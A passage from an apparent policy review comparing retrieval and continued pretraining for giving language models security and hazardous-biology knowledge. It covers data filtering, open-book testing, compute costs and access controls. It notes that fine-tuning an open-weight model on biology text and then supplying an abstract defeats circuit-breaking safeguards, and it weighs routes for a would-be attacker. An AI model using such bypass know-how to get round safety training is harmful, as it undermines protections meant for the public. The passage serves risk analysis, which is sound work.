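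Inconsistent vocabulary causes much of the trouble. One security company calls a Russian state-backed group APT29, another Cozy Bear and another Nobelium, so a search for one name misses reports that use the others. Reports also use ordinary verbs for an intruder's actions, while the catalogues use formal technical names. *CTIFoundry* (2026), a later paper that builds on the benchmark, adds that near-identical catalogue entries can mislead a model so badly that it is sometimes less accurate with retrieval than when answering from memory.

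Specialist training might help here, since a model that already knows the three names belong to one group can search for all of them. But Cheng and colleagues closed much of the gap without further training by redesigning the search. General-purpose improvements, such as re-ranking the results or alternating between searching and reasoning, recovered at most 5% of what the tailored designs did. Good retrieval in a specialist field therefore requires someone to supply knowledge of the field to either the search software or the model.

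### Models that lack the knowledge but can read it

Unlike the comparisons so far, *Deep Ignorance* involves a hazardous subject. It tests an extreme case, in which developers deliberately kept threat-related biology out of a model's training. O'Brien and colleagues examined whether such models could still use that knowledge when someone supplied it.

Researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Experts had to know the answer, other people had to find the question hard without the abstract, and anyone had to be able to answer it after reading the abstract. The researchers then tested the models "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract included.

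The filtered models and the control model trained on everything all did well on the open-book test. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about them. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial with the abstract in view. It shows that a filtered model can extract a stated fact from a technical passage, but not that it can judge the passage's reliability or combine it with nineteen others.

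The group also tried a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of other text unchanged. Models with this protection resisted answering even when given the abstract, but none resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on biology text and then supplied the abstract. Anyone can do both with an open-weight model, so circuit breaking makes hazardous answers harder to get but does not prevent them.

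O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model is likely to offer limited uplift. This argument is strongest for facts that one search would find. It is weaker for a novice who would not understand the paper the search finds, because language models are good at explaining difficult documents.

### When training and retrieval work better together

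Someone with a specialist corpus can both train a model on it and let the model search it. In the 2023 study's 30 MMLU comparisons, the trained model with retrieval beat the untrained model with retrieval in eight, tied in five and lost in 17. On the news questions it lost every time, and Mistral 7B's accuracy with retrieval fell from 87.5% to 81.0% after training on the original text.

A simple model explains why. Let h be the chance that the search finds the right passage, r the model's accuracy when it has that passage, and c its accuracy from memory. If a failed search does no harm, overall accuracy is

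A = h × r + (1 − h) × c

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when the search finds the right passage (r = 0.95) and 50% from memory (c = 0.5). If the search succeeds 90% of the time (h = 0.9), overall accuracy is 90.5%. Training that raises c by five points then adds only half a point, because the model seldom needs its memory, and if the same training lowers r by five points, that drop reduces accuracy by 4.5 points. If the search succeeds only 40% of the time (h = 0.4), accuracy is 68% and the better memory adds three points. Training on facts therefore helps more when the search often fails, while preserving the model's reading ability matters more when the search usually works.

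Training can also improve h by teaching a model to write better queries, as in the query-rewriting study mentioned earlier. It might improve r too if the model practises with a search tool, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's biology training.

The form of the training text also matters. Abonizio and colleagues describe earlier work on synthetic continued pretraining in which a model trained on varied, generated text still beat its base model when both had the original documents. They also describe an agricultural study in which fine-tuning and retrieval reinforced each other. The 2023 losses came from training on raw text and plain paraphrases. Neither group tested security or hazardous biology.

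A third way to combine retrieval with further training is to use retrieval when preparing the training data. When Levi and colleagues removed the search step from their pipeline, their smallest model's average score on nine security tests fell from 72.7% to 71.1%. Search contributed about a fifth of the model's gain over its base, and the finished model keeps that benefit without a search tool.

### Practical differences for a would-be attacker

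Retrieval takes less computation to set up than further training, though neither takes much. Splitting Cisco's 5.1 billion tokens into passages of 512 tokens, each sharing 64 with the next, gives about 11 million passages. Their embeddings would take up about 47 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Embedding the text requires only a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 335 million parameters would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a sixtieth of what it takes to train an eight-billion-parameter model on the same corpus, and about three GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier.

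| | Web search | Search of a private library | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Almost nothing | Collecting documents, a few GPU-hours | Collecting documents, hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours |
| Cost of each question | Several searches and extra reading | Extra reading | None |
| Skill | Little | Moderate, more in fields with confusing vocabulary | Considerable, unless someone has published the model |
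| Works offline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Records held by others | Search queries | Downloads of the documents | Downloads of the documents, and perhaps rented computing |
| Paywalled text | Often abstracts only | Whatever the owner has obtained | Whatever the trainer had obtained |
| Shows its sources | Yes | Yes | No |

Web search is the only route that sends each question to an outside company, which can log it, refuse it or show it to investigators. A person with an open-weight model and a library on disk sends nothing after the original downloads, and bulk downloads of biomedical papers are ordinary for researchers. Legitimate users also value this privacy. Levi and colleagues note that many companies need security models on their own premises because they cannot send sensitive records to an outside service.

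The two offline routes differ most in what they pass on to other people. A library of licensed papers helps only those who have the files, and sharing it means openly copying the papers. Anyone who downloads a model trained on the same papers gets some of their content. For text that only a few organisations hold, such as private threat reports, publishing a trained model could therefore spread knowledge that a retrieval system would keep inside the organisation.

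Retrieval also has an advantage when sources conflict. If nine pages in a corpus give an outdated figure and one gives a correction, the training loss is lowest when the model assigns 90% probability to the outdated figure. A trained model will therefore usually repeat that figure without indicating that sources disagree. A retrieval system can show both figures with their dates, but only if it finds the correction. If all ten pages match the question equally well and the system picks five, it misses the correction half the time. PaperQA2 has a mode that searches for papers contradicting a given claim, and experts agreed with about 70% of the contradictions it found in biology papers.

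### Controls on models and on documents

These results suggest that withholding a specialist model protects little when the facts are in the open literature. Withholding it matters more when training teaches a skill, as it seems to for weakness mapping, or when the training text is private.

If a base model's training data has been filtered, an attacker who wants hazardous facts has to find the documents that contain them, so the filter's value depends on how hard those documents are to find. The same is true of the access tiers that biosecurity researchers have proposed for the most sensitive data. When the documents are restricted, an attacker can't get the facts from them or from a filtered public model, but when a search turns them up, the filter is only an inconvenience.

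If a publisher or archive restricts a file, systems that search the live web will stop finding it, but private libraries and trained weights are unaffected. Screening therefore has to happen before an open-weight model is trained on a specialist corpus. Casper and colleagues' concern that individually harmless documents can add up to a hazard also applies to retrieval libraries, because a model can read several passages together.

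O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge out of the model and in a separate database that the company opens only to trusted users. Google does a version of this with Sec-Gemini, which it offered free to selected organisations for research while keeping the live data itself. This option is open to developers of closed models but not to open-weight developers, who cannot control who uses a model or which databases they connect to it once its weights are public.
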